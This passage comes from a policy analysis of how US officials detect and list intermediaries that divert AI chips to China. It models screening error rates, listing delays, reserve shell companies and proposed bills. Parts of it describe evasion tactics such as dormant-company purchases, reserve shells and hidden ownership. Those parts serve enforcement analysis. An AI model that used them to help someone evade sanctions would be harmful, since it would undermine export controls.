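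The 72 percent figure assumes that the signals are independent, and they may not be. An honest new company is also likely to have a sparse website, few staff and no data centre yet. If half of the honest companies flagged by the first signal are also flagged by the second, about 248 honest companies remain instead of 25, and only 21 percent of double flags are correct. A registry link to a listed company and a shortage of power should be closer to independent, because they come from different sources and honest firms would be flagged for different reasons.

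The other assumption is that 1 percent of buyers are intermediaries. If the true share were 0.1 percent, a buyer flagged by both signals would be an intermediary 20 percent of the time, even if the signals were independent. Nobody knows the true share, and it probably varies a lot by country and order size.

The rates of 80 and 5 percent are also illustrative. To measure them, researchers would need a sample of intermediaries and a sample of honest buyers, but they only know about the intermediaries that were caught. A signal tested on those would look more accurate than it is. Networks can also adapt once they know what sellers check. For example, they can defeat a check on the formation date by buying a dormant company instead of registering a new one.

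These error rates matter less when a flag only prompts questions to the customer. Calling 575 customers to ask about their electricity supply costs little compared with the price of the servers, and most honest buyers could answer in a day. But the same flags would be a poor basis for adding all 575 to a restricted-party list.

### What exists before the first shipment

Signals based on a company's identity are available from the start, but the clearest evidence of diversion appears only after the chips have moved.

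| Signal | When it first exists | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Directors, address, formation date and registered owners | Registration | Anyone, if the register is public |
| A business that does not fit the order | First order | The seller |
| Too little power or space | First order, but clearer as orders add up | The seller, the landlord and the electricity supplier |
| Money from an unexpected source | First payment, often before shipping | The seller and the banks |
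| Customs records of onward shipment | After the first shipment | Customs officials, and later buyers of trade data |
| Missing or dummy servers | After delivery | Auditors and officials |
| A Chinese purchase notice | Often months after diversion | Anyone who searches the notices |

The findings of C4ADS and All Eyes on Wagner come from trade and purchase records that became available too late to stop the shipments they describe, though they can help officials stop a network's next one. The best early evidence is mostly private. A seller knows what its customer ordered, and a bank knows who paid, but BIS normally knows neither unless somebody reports it or the sale needs a licence.

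At least one early signal about Megaspeed was available. The company had once used its Chinese parent's name, which a search of corporate records at its first purchase would probably have revealed. That alone was a reason to ask who now controlled the company and where its money came from, but it was not evidence of diversion, since many honest Singaporean firms have had Chinese parents.

The November 2026 licence requirement gives BIS a better chance to use these signals in time. For most sales to the five countries, officials can now search company registers, add up a buyer's previous orders and ask about power before the chips leave. They would be checking companies that nobody has accused, many with no listed neighbour, so they would have to deal with the false alarms calculated above.

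Sellers or BIS could also split large orders, releasing the second batch only after an inspector had seen the first one running. Evidence that normally comes after the chips have left would then be available before most of them shipped. Company-1's purchases in the quarter to June 2024 were about 4 percent of what it eventually bought. If Super Micro had required those servers to be running before it sold any more, the dummy servers would not have passed, and most of the $2.5 billion worth might never have shipped.

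## Whether faster listing reduces diversion or moves it to new companies

Once officials have found an intermediary, the effect of listing it depends on how soon the network behind it can buy through another company. The network loses almost nothing if switching takes a week, but it loses a year's supply of chips if it needs that long to build a convincing cloud company.

Researchers do not seem to have published a model that compares these two speeds for chip intermediaries. The model here is illustrative and uses invented inputs, so it cannot show how much diversion BIS would stop. Its purpose is to show which facts matter most, and there is some evidence on those.

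### One company at a time

Suppose a network buys through one company at a time. Each new company needs s months to open accounts, find premises and persuade a supplier to sell to it before it can buy. BIS lists the first company L months after it forms, and its purchases stop that day. The network forms a successor d months after the listing.

Each cycle lasts L + d months, and the network buys during L − s of them, so it spends (L − s) ÷ (L + d) of its time buying. The table is based on assumed times of four months to set up (s = 4) and two months to form a successor (d = 2).

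| Listing delay | Months buying | Length of cycle | Share of time buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 months | 40 | 46 | 87% |
| 24 months | 20 | 26 | 77% |
| 12 months | 8 | 14 | 57% |
| 6 months | 2 | 8 | 25% |

In the model, cutting Megaspeed's delay of about 44 months to 24 lowers the share only from 87 to 77 percent, while cutting a 12-month delay to six lowers it from 57 to 25 percent. The closer the delay is to the set-up time, the more each month saved lowers the share. If BIS always listed companies within four months, the network would never buy anything.

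The assumption that purchases stop on the day of the listing is optimistic, because goods in transit may still arrive and some resellers do not check the list. If purchases continued for two months after each listing, the share would rise from 25 to 50 percent at a six-month delay and from 77 to 85 percent at a 24-month delay. Lax sellers therefore raise the share most when listing is fast.

### Orders that grow

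The table assumes that a company buys the same amount every month, but the biggest known intermediaries, such as Company-1 in the Super Micro case, increased their purchases over time.

Suppose instead that a company's orders start near zero and rise by the same amount each month. Its total purchases then grow with the square of the time it spends buying. A company that buys for 20 months gets 20² ÷ 2 = 200 units, and one that buys for eight months gets 32. Dividing by the cycle lengths of 26 and 14 months gives an average flow of 7.7 units a month with a 24-month delay and 2.3 with a 12-month delay. Halving the delay cuts the flow by about 70 percent, compared with 26 percent when orders are flat.

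When a company's orders are growing, the most chips also pass through it in the last months before its listing. In the model, listing Megaspeed right after the June 2025 check, instead of 17 months later, would have cut the average flow by about 9 percent if orders were flat and by almost half if they were rising.

This is the model's strongest support for faster listing, and it depends on the successor starting small. A supplier may well limit its first sales to an unknown customer. But a successor can inherit its predecessor's customers, money and contacts, as Nettrix's rapid growth suggests. If it can start at its predecessor's level, most of the extra benefit disappears.

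### How quickly networks replace a company

A few cases give dates for a listing and for the company that followed it.

| Listed company | Date | Possible replacement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing E-Science | July 2021 | Microblox | 7 days |
| Sugon | June 2019 | Nettrix, December 2019 | About 6 months |
| Arttronix | April 2023 | ETS International, May 2024 | About 12 months |
| Hongkong Himark | September 2023 | None found by July 2024 | Not applicable |

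The date for Nettrix comes from Asia Times, which reports that the company's founder was a Sugon vice-president until just before then. That date puts Nettrix's own listing delay at about 63 months. A server maker called Changkuai may already be the third company in the line. The Wire China found that it had applied for ten patents, all naming the same three people, who also appear on patents from Sugon and Nettrix. Engineers change jobs, so this is a reason to investigate Changkuai but doesn't prove that it is a successor.

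The two Hong Kong cases come from *Beneath the Harbor* (Bickett, 2024), a report on sanctions evasion for the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation. The Treasury sanctioned Arttronix on 19 April 2023 for supplying parts for Iranian drones. Its company secretary resigned two days later, and within ten days its owners had resolved to close it. In April 2024 Li Jianwang, one of the two owners, applied to register ETS International, and the registry approved it a week later.

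The new company's only registered shareholder was Wu Chang, whose home address was the flat that Li and Arttronix's other owner had given as theirs. Li was the director of both companies, but a registry search would not have shown this because the registry does not index Chinese identity numbers. Bickett found the link by comparing the filings. Even if BIS had listed Li and the Affiliates Rule had been in force, a seller who trusted the registry would have seen an unlisted owner.

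Li probably did not need a year to start again, because registering a company in Hong Kong can take as little as 48 hours, according to StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2025). Li might also have traded through somebody else's company in the meantime, in which case the true replacement time was close to zero. The same uncertainty applies to Himark, because Bickett could only check whether its director held other directorships in Hong Kong.

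With a 12-month listing delay and four months of setting up, a network that replaces its company in a week can buy for 65 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for one that takes a year. The four cases cannot show which is more typical because investigators chose them for looking suspicious, and only Nettrix dealt in AI hardware.

A broader sample comes from StateWatch, a Ukrainian think tank, which used Russian customs data to identify 55 Hong Kong companies that sent Russia at least $55 million of restricted high-priority goods between January 2024 and February 2025. StateWatch found that 38 percent were formed after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and concludes that new evasion schemes emerged rapidly. But the other 34 companies already existed before the invasion. Some of the trade moved to established firms, which need little time to set up and which a check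 on formation dates would miss.

### Companies held in reserve

A network can form its next company before BIS lists the current one. If the new company has finished setting up by the day of the listing, the network never stops buying. In the formula, d is then −4, and the share is (L − 4) ÷ (L − 4), or 100 percent, however quickly BIS lists each company.

Networks seem to keep several companies at once. According to a New York Times investigation carried by The Japan Times (2024), at least four companies shared an apparently unoccupied office at 135 Bonham Strand in Hong Kong. Shell companies at that address had acquired millions of restricted chips and sensors for Russian military technology firms.

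A listed group may also already have a suitable company. Inspur's renamed California business, Aivres, kept the same offices and staff, according to Eastern Mirror, so the group did not need time to set up a replacement. Aivres later exported more than $3 billion worth of servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Suppose BIS sometimes finds the reserve companies and lists them together with the active one. The network then cannot buy for the six months it takes to form and set up a new company. If BIS does not find the reserves, one of them takes over immediately. The table gives the share of time the network spends buying if each company buys for 20 months before it is listed, as with the 24-month delay above, or for eight months, as with the 12-month delay.

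| How often BIS also lists the reserves | 20 months of buying | 8 months of buying |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% |
| Half the time | 87% | 73% |
| Always | 77% | 57% |

In this model, listing one company after eight months of buying has no effect if officials miss its reserve companies. Listing the whole network after 20 months cuts the network's buying time by almost a quarter. Officials can therefore have a good reason to delay a listing if they are using the time to map the network. Mapping the network in the Megaspeed case should not have taken long.

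Faster listing still reduces diversion by a network with reserve companies if each one has to build up its orders from a low level. If orders rise steadily, cutting the buying time from 20 months to eight reduces the average flow by 60 percent, even if the network never pauses. Reserves cancel this gain completely only if they can buy on the same scale as the company they replace. That seems plausible for a shell company that orders a few servers at a time, but much less so for a cloud company that places billion-dollar orders, because suppliers would expect its replacement to have its own data centres and financing.

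Governments can go on listing a few companies at a time for years. Bickett reports that the United States had sanctioned 31 Hong Kong companies linked to Triliance, an Iranian oil network, over ten rounds, or about three a round. Each round may have raised the network's costs, but another was still needed after each of the first nine.

BIS can list an address to restrict reserve companies whose names it doesn't know. It first did this in June 2024, with eight addresses in Hong Kong, according to Global Financial Integrity, a research group that studies illicit finance. The restrictions apply to any company that uses a listed address, including one formed later. The tactic would work well against a group like the one at Bonham Strand, but a network can rent another address. It also restricts honest companies that use the same formation agent.

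Another option is to act against the businesses that create and run such companies. *Complex Systems of Secrecy* (2023), a study of oligarchs' offshore networks, analysed what happens to a network when parts of it are missing. It concluded that governments should consider sanctioning the professionals who serve the wealthy as well as the wealthy themselves. Bickett makes a similar recommendation for logistics firms, insurers and corporate service providers. The quick resignation of Arttronix's company secretary suggests that some of these firms fear sanctions, and a formation agent with hundreds of clients has much more to lose than a shell company.

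### A different chance for each company

The time BIS takes to list a company varies, so it is more realistic to assume that a company has a fixed chance of being listed each month once it starts buying. A 5 percent chance gives an average of 20 months of buying, and a 12.5 percent chance gives eight. If orders are flat, the network spends 77 percent of its time buying in the first case and 57 percent in the second, the same as before.

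When a company's orders rise over time, randomness in when companies are listed greatly increases the average flow, because a few companies stay unlisted much longer than the rest. If each company has a 5 percent chance of being listed each month, about 13 percent stay unlisted for more than 40 months, and they make about two-thirds of all purchases. The average flow is nearly twice what it would be if BIS listed every company after exactly 20 months.

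BIS would therefore gain more by targeting the oldest and largest buyers than by quickly listing many new shell companies. The average listing delay can also be misleading, because BIS could shorten it by listing many tiny companies while one large buyer kept buying.

The real monthly chance of being listed may be far below 5 percent. StateWatch found that about ten of the 11 suppliers founded in 2023 were not under sanctions when it checked roughly two years later. One sanctioned company in 11 over two years is about 0.4 percent a month. The true figure is probably higher, since companies that governments sanctioned early may have stopped exporting before StateWatch's data begin. At 0.4 percent, though, a network would spend 98 percent of its time buying, and doubling the chance would lower that only to 95 percent.

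Many companies would close before anyone listed them. Bickett reports that BIS added Speed Business Trading (Hongkong) to the Entity List almost two years after the company dissolved. A listing that late can still warn sellers about the people involved, but it cannot stop the company from buying.

Faster listing also does less to reduce diversion when officials never find some of the companies. Suppose BIS ever detects only a quarter of networks, in line with Epoch AI's rough guess for diversion as a whole, and the others buy continuously. With flat orders, halving the delay from 24 months to 12 would cut the total flow by about 5 percent, compared with 26 percent if BIS detected every network.

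### Many small shells or a few large fronts

In *AI chip smuggling into China* (October 2023), published before the large cases became public, Grunewald and Aird described two ways smuggling might grow by 2025. They assumed that people with links to the Chinese state would aim for large volumes and that the United States would take no new measures.

In one scenario, smugglers form many shell companies, perhaps posing as start-ups, trading firms or biotech companies, and each buys about 100 chips a year. The researchers counted 21 official Nvidia distributors in the likely transit countries and expected the number to grow by a factor of 1.7. They assumed that 60 percent of the distributors would be selling to shell companies at any given time, about three each. That makes roughly 64 shell companies (21 × 1.7 × 0.6 × 3).

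Their simulation gave a median of 1,500 smuggled chips a year, with a 95 percent range from 10 to 190,000. The median is a very rough guide, because multiplying the central assumptions gives about 6,300 chips after small losses in transit. Grunewald and Aird thought enforcement would not significantly impede this scheme, because BIS lacked the staff to pursue so many small violations and smugglers could easily form new shell companies or switch distributors.

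In the other scenario, smugglers run about two real cloud companies as fronts. Each buys around 8,000 chips a year directly from Nvidia or a server maker and sends about 80 percent of them to China. The median estimate for this scenario was 14,000 chips a year. Running these companies takes more investment, including software, a website and a contract for data-centre space, and the smugglers lose part of it if the front is shut down. An export enforcement expert told the researchers that such a scheme could go unnoticed for years.

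Faster listing has very different effects in the two scenarios. The table assumes that a small shell takes a month to set up and that the network can replace it in a week, as with Microblox. For the cloud front, it assumes a setup time of eight months, about the time between Megaspeed's split from its Chinese parent and its partnership with Nvidia. The replacement time is six months, the time between Sugon's listing and the founding of Nettrix.

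| Listing delay | Small shell: share of time buying | Cloud front: share of time buying |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 95% | 53% |
| 12 months | 90% | 22% |
| 6 months | 80% | 0% |

The small shells also take much more work to list. To keep up with 64 of them, BIS would have to make about 32 listings a year at a 24-month delay and 123 at a six-month delay. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reports that BIS has added an average of 140 Chinese firms a year since 2018. BIS would need almost that many more listings just to cut the shells' buying time from 95 to 80 percent. A licence requirement for the country would reach every shell there without any listings.

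The known cases look much more like the cloud fronts, since Company-1 and Megaspeed dominate Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions. The two companies also allegedly diverted far more chips than Grunewald and Aird expected a front to divert. The researchers forecast 5,500 chips in total for 2025, with an upper limit of 200,000, while Epoch AI estimates about 280,000.

Large cases are easier to notice, though, so the table probably leaves out many small shells. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in China, many of which had dozens of chips to sell each month. Some of that stock may have come through the large fronts, but nobody knows how much. Listing a few companies quickly could cut diversion a lot if most of the stock came through those fronts, but faster listing would do little if it came from many small buyers.

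### What a listing does to the company

Evidence that a listing hurts the listed company is much better than evidence about its effect on the network. Albertson and colleagues, economists at the research organisation MITRE, studied Chinese firms' accounts from 2012 to 2024. They compared changes in listed firms' finances after listing with changes at similar unlisted firms over the same years. Of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list, 149 had enough data.

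| Measure | Average effect of listing |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Down 58% |
| Cash | Down 51% |
| Total assets | Down 36% |
| Employees | Down 33% |
| Profit before tax | No significant change |
| Solvency ratio | No significant change |

Listed firms' revenue was 35 percent lower after one year and 82 percent lower after five, although the five-year figure comes only from firms that BIS listed before 2020. Firms in electronics and computing lost revenue sooner than others. Albertson and colleagues conclude that listed firms have "limited options to circumvent" their dependence on American supplies.

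That conclusion goes further than the data allow. The economists say in a footnote that they could not systematically track whether listed firms created new companies to get around the restrictions. If a listed firm moves half of its lost business to an unlisted related company, its own revenue still falls by 58 percent, but the group loses only 29 percent of the firm's original revenue. Sugon's accounts would record the sales it lost after 2019, but not those that Nettrix gained.

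Albertson and colleagues also cite research that suggests some displacement. A 2025 study by He and Lyu found that when BIS lists one company in a Chinese business group, innovation increases at other companies in the group. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani and co-authors found that Chinese companies made up for lost American suppliers by turning to suppliers in China and other countries. Neither finding is about chip smuggling, and advanced AI chips are harder to replace than most goods.

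The 149 firms are also very different from a typical intermediary. Their revenue before listing averaged about 700 million yuan, or roughly $100 million. The sample includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing, which excludes any shell company that closed within a year, as Arttronix tried to do. Leaving out firms that went out of business soon after listing also helps explain why solvency did not change. The study covers only firms in China, whereas the intermediaries that matter most for AI chips are in Southeast Asia.

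Megaspeed's listing is hard to use as a more direct test because Malaysia's licence requirement took effect four days earlier. Researchers could search Malaysian trade records in 2027 for new companies buying on Megaspeed's scale, but a fall in the country's imports could be due to either measure. A sudden rise in purchases by new companies in a country without the requirement would suggest that diversion had moved, but it would still be hard to tell which measure had moved it.

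## When the evidence is strong enough to list

Officials have to decide when to list a suspected intermediary without knowing for certain that it diverts chips. They may ruin an honest company if they act too early, but the chips will be gone if they wait too long. Decision theory gives a way to weigh these mistakes against each other and to judge proposed rules for when to list.

### The break-even probability

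Let p be the probability that a company diverts chips, B the benefit of stopping a company that does, and C the harm of listing one that doesn't. B includes only the benefit of preventing future sales.

The expected benefit of listing a company is p × B, where p is the probability that it is diverting chips and B is the benefit of listing a company that is. The expected harm is (1 − p) × C, where C is the harm of listing a company that is not. The expected benefit is larger than the expected harm when p is more than C ÷ (B + C). If B is four times C, the threshold is 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20 percent.

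In the earlier screening example, one warning sign raised the chance that a buyer was an intermediary to 14 percent, and two independent signs raised it to 72 percent. If the threshold for listing is 20 percent, BIS should investigate a company with one sign and list a company with two.

| B compared with C | Threshold | One flag (14%) | Two flags (72%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | Investigate | Investigate |
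| Equal | 50% | Investigate | List |
| Four times | 20% | Investigate | List |
| Nine times | 10% | List | List |

Nobody has measured B or C for chip intermediaries, so the ratio of four is only an illustration, but the listing decision is not very sensitive to it. One flag justifies a listing only if B is more than about six times C, while two flags justify it unless B is less than about 40 percent of C.

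The benefit of listing, B, also differs between companies. It is larger for a cloud company placing billion-dollar orders than for a small shell company that its owners can replace in a week. It is smaller in Malaysia than in Taiwan, because BIS can now refuse a licence for chips going to a Malaysian buyer even if that buyer is unlisted. BIS should therefore want stronger evidence before listing a small Malaysian reseller than before listing a large Taiwanese one.

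The law allows a fairly low threshold for listing. Under its regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add parties to the Entity List if they are "reasonably believed" to be involved in activities against US interests, or to pose a "significant risk" of becoming involved. The regulations do not set a numerical probability or require proof of a violation. BIS listed Megaspeed on the second ground, although no authority has found that the company broke the rules.

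Megaspeed says that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found no violations, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. None of the three has publicly confirmed this, IBTimes UK reports. A clean inspection may not be enough to clear a company. Suppose a company with two flags passes a third check that catches 80 percent of intermediaries and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest firms. The chance that it is an intermediary falls from 72 to 35 percent, still above the 20 percent threshold.

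### What officials gain by waiting

The 20 percent threshold applies if officials have to decide today, but they can also wait for more evidence. Deciding when to stop waiting is an optimal-stopping problem. Each month, officials should compare the value of listing now with the expected value of checking for another month and then making the best decision available, and they should list as soon as listing now has the higher value.

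In the screening example, 575 companies have one flag, of which 80 are intermediaries and 495 are honest. Suppose that a mistaken listing does 1 unit of harm and that stopping an intermediary today has a benefit of 4 units. Each month of delay lowers that benefit by 0.5 because the intermediary diverts more chips. A check takes a month and is as accurate as the original flag.

| What BIS does | Intermediaries listed | Honest companies listed | Net gain |
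|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all 575 now | 80 | 495 | 80 × 4 − 495 = −175 |
| Lists nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks for a month, then lists companies with a second flag | 64 | 25 | 64 × 3.5 − 25 = 199 |

Checking for a month is clearly best, even though 16 intermediaries escape. After that, BIS should stop checking the 89 companies with two flags. Another month of checks would clear nearly all of the 25 honest companies among them, but it would also miss about 13 more intermediaries and give the rest longer to buy. The gain would fall from 199 to about 152.

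The option to check further raises the threshold for listing a company immediately. If officials can make one more check, they should list at once only when p is above 44 percent. If they can keep checking every month without a limit, the threshold is about 57 percent. A company at 72 percent is above all of these thresholds.

Checks are less useful if they repeat what officials already know. If half of the honest companies with one flag also fail the next check, 21 percent of the companies that fail it are intermediaries. That would have been just enough to list a company before the month of delay, which reduced B to 3.5 and raised the threshold to 22 percent.

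Waiting can also help officials list a whole network together. BIS did this with Megaspeed and six related companies, 17 months after its check of Megaspeed. Suppose listing one company alone is worth only 1 unit because a reserve company takes over, while listing the network is worth 4. If the value of listing the network falls by 0.5 a month, waiting is better than listing the one company immediately only if officials find the reserve companies within six months.

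Keeping a criminal investigation secret is another reason to wait, at least until officials have visited the suspects.

However, BIS can list a company without revealing its evidence. It described no transaction when it listed Megaspeed. BIS must publish temporary denial orders, but the rules let it state its reasons in a way that protects an investigation. Prosecutors would also have less reason to delay a listing if they had more time to bring charges afterwards. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) voted 44–0 for a bill that would set a ten-year limit on bringing export control cases. The current limit is five years, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

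### What a month of waiting costs

The harm from waiting depends on how fast the intermediary is buying. Megaspeed imported an average of about $140 million of Nvidia hardware a month between March 2023 and November 2025, but at least $787 million in November 2025 alone. Officials who used the average to estimate the harm from delay would have set it far too low.

A company that expects to be listed also has a reason to buy as much as it can first. The New York Times had reported on the Megaspeed investigation in October 2025, the month before that surge. A buying rush could explain the timing, but older orders could too. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), McGuire has also asked whether Nvidia's own ban on sales to Megaspeed covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix.

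If the company in the example learns of the investigation and buys four months' worth of chips in one month, listing it after the check is worth only 2 units instead of 3.5. The threshold for listing it immediately, without the check, therefore falls from 44 to 28 percent.

Officials can search company registers and shipping records without alerting anyone, but a site visit shows the company that they suspect it. They should therefore do these searches first and be ready to decide on a listing soon after a visit.

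Reuters named DeepSeek and CXMT as companies awaiting a listing, and they have since had at least five months to order whatever they wanted before losing access.

### A deadline for publishing the committee's decision

A publication deadline has the strongest case of the proposed timing rules because it applies after the committee has judged the evidence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a final decision to list a company counts as every agency's clearance to publish the listing, so it needs no further interagency review and only has to be drafted.

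At the illustrative rate above, a listing worth 4 units loses all its value in eight months. By December 2026, the names the committee approved in 2025 had been waiting for at least 11 months. Many of them were not chip intermediaries.

The best argument against a deadline is that a listing may provoke Beijing, which would harm the United States whether or not the company is guilty. Including this diplomatic harm, D, changes the threshold to (C + D) ÷ (B + C). If D equals C and B is four times C, the threshold doubles from 20 to 40 percent. A company at 72 percent would still qualify unless D were more than 2.6 times C. Diplomatic harm that large is plausible for DeepSeek but not for a small reseller.

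Congress has focused on the committee's voting process. The *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Ann Wagner introduced in March, would let any member agency submit a name directly to the whole committee. Members would have to vote within 30 days of the submission, rather than within 30 days of the chair circulating the name. The chair could add 15 days for more information only if the agency that proposed the name agreed, and the chair could not override the vote. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 44–0 in April. Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a companion bill in June (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Introduces Legislation to Limit Chinese Communist Party Influence on American Technology*, 2026).

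This would help if Commerce had kept the Megaspeed proposal from reaching a vote. There is some sign that Commerce did not see the decision as the committee's. IBTimes UK, citing Axios, reports that BIS head Kessler told officials who raised the company with him, "That's a decision for the secretary."

The bill as introduced has no deadline for publication. The chair would notify a senior Commerce official, who "may implement" the changes, so Commerce could have held back the names approved in 2025 just as easily under this bill.

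A better bill would also require BIS to publish a listing within, say, 30 days of the vote. It could let the President postpone publication for a fixed period by giving Congress a confidential written reason. Without a limit on postponements, the deadline would probably have little effect. Commerce could still discourage other agencies from proposing names, which would hide the delay at an earlier step. Publishing the vote date with each listing would at least show how long approved names had waited.

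### Provisional listings

BIS could also act earlier by making a listing provisional, so that it lapses after 180 days unless the committee confirms it. Senator Pete Ricketts's MEGA Act, a bill to force a decision on Megaspeed, has a similar feature. According to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026), licence requirements with a presumption of denial would apply immediately, while Commerce decided.

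A provisional listing lowers C because an honest company loses less business. If it halved C in the example, the threshold would fall from 20 to 11 percent, low enough for BIS to list a company with a single flag. But checking all 575 companies for a month first would bring a larger gain, about 199 units compared with about 73 for provisionally listing them all. Provisional listing does better only if the check would take more than about five months, and even then it would put 495 honest companies on a public blacklist.

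This suggests saving provisional listings for cases where officials can't get evidence quickly, such as when the company refuses an inspection. The committee can also reduce C by making the listing narrower. It already sets the licence requirement and review policy for each entry, so it could restrict a suspected reseller's purchases of advanced AI chips but not of ordinary computers. Wagner's bill would make new listings broader by default, with a presumption of denial for everything under US export rules unless the members who voted for the listing chose otherwise.

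BIS might lack the staff to confirm provisional listings in time. Companies that do divert chips would then come off the list because their reviews were unfinished, or officials would renew every entry to be safe. The eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials* offers a partial model. BIS must request a renewal at least 20 days before a denial order expires and explain why the order is still necessary. The company can object in writing and ask for a hearing.

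### Ties to listed companies

Some people want a company's connections to start the listing process automatically. Power argues for this in *The MCF Gap*, a post for Sayari, a data company that sells the software agencies would use to find such companies. "MCF" stands for military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between its military and commercial companies. Power proposes that any Chinese company with documented links to the military and to sensitive technology become a candidate for listing "within a defined period", and counts more than 1,000 companies with such links, fewer than 200 of them on a US list.

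Power does not say how long the period should be or how strong a tie has to be. It also says that the United States lists companies only after they are caught, but this is wrong about the law, because the Entity List also covers companies that pose a significant risk. At the recent average of 140 Chinese additions a year, BIS would need nearly six years to list the roughly 800 missing companies. Most of them would be in China, where a listing adds little to the restrictions on AI chips.

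The idea would be more useful if it triggered a review rather than a listing, and if it applied to companies abroad that share an owner, director or address with a listed firm. It would have brought Microblox, the apparent successor to Beijing E-Science, to the committee's attention within weeks. It would also catch innocent companies, possibly including Siam AI, whose chief executive used to run OBON. A tie to a listed firm is usually only one warning sign, so by itself it justifies a month of checking but not a listing.

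BIS wouldn't need a new law to require a search for affiliates and successors 30 and 180 days after each listing. Its rules already direct the committee to review the Entity List regularly and consider adding affiliates of listed companies, but they set no date for the review, and Inspur's known subsidiaries went unlisted for two years. Scheduled searches would catch companies like Microblox with little extra work.

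### Faster removal

Listing a party on weaker evidence is easier to justify if mistakes can be corrected quickly. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) widened the grounds for listing, it also wrote into the rules a listed party's right to ask for removal. That right is weaker because removal requires a unanimous vote and a refusal cannot be appealed within the agency.

Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary that lent to Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, may test the listing system. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* describes a legal challenge that Alibaba can afford, but a small reseller with the same complaint might go out of business before winning.

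Congress could give listed companies an appeal like the one for temporary denial orders. In those appeals, an administrative law judge has 10 working days to make a recommendation, and the head of BIS then has five to decide, so the company gets an answer in about three weeks. Allowing removal by majority vote, at least in the first year, would also prevent one agency from keeping a mistaken entry on the list. Wagner's bill would apply the same 30-day deadline to removal proposals as to additions, but only committee members could submit them.

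BIS makes only about one removal for every 51 additions, which could be because it makes few mistakes or because it seldom corrects them. Making removal easier would also attract requests from companies that do divert chips, so a company seeking removal should have to provide evidence that is hard to fake. An honest cloud company can let inspectors choose servers at random and watch them run, which a company whose chips are in China can't do.

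### Staff and data

More staff would help mainly by shortening the checks. If the check in the example took four months instead of one, the gain would fall from 199 units to 103.

Kessler told Congress in July that enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The administration wants to nearly double the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

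| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officers abroad | 25 | 65 |

Mondaq gives a lower figure for enforcement, about $255 million. Either way, the increase is small compared with the trade it is meant to police. The extra $179 million in Kessler's figures is less than a quarter of the value of Megaspeed's November 2025 imports.

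Congress may not provide all the money. The Bureau of Industry and Security requested $303 million in its *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* (2025) and got $235 million. For fiscal 2027, the Senate bill would give the bureau $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that BIS's budget request would pay for 290 new special agents but only 57 new analysts. Agents build cases against companies that officials already suspect, while analysts are more likely to notice new ones. The extra officers abroad should also help, since they carry out end-use checks. The article notes that the request doesn't mention the backlog of licence applications. BIS wrote the request months before it began requiring licences for five more countries, so the staff who now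 have to review buyers there may be as overstretched as the investigators.

Avellar and Grunewald think that even $450 million would not fully close the gap, partly because BIS relies on outdated technology. They suggest an online platform where companies upload export documents and language models review them. BIS can already see the shipment details that exporters file before goods leave the United States, so a better system could keep a running total for each buyer and flag any whose orders exceed its data centre's capacity. The system would miss servers shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia unless BIS combined the filings with licence applications and sellers' records.

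GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) also recommended that Commerce improve its workforce planning and information sharing. More money or software would not have sped up the Megaspeed listing much if, as reported, BIS already had enough evidence in 2025. They would help more with cases that officials drop because of staff turnover, such as the failed Hong Kong check in the inspector general's audit.
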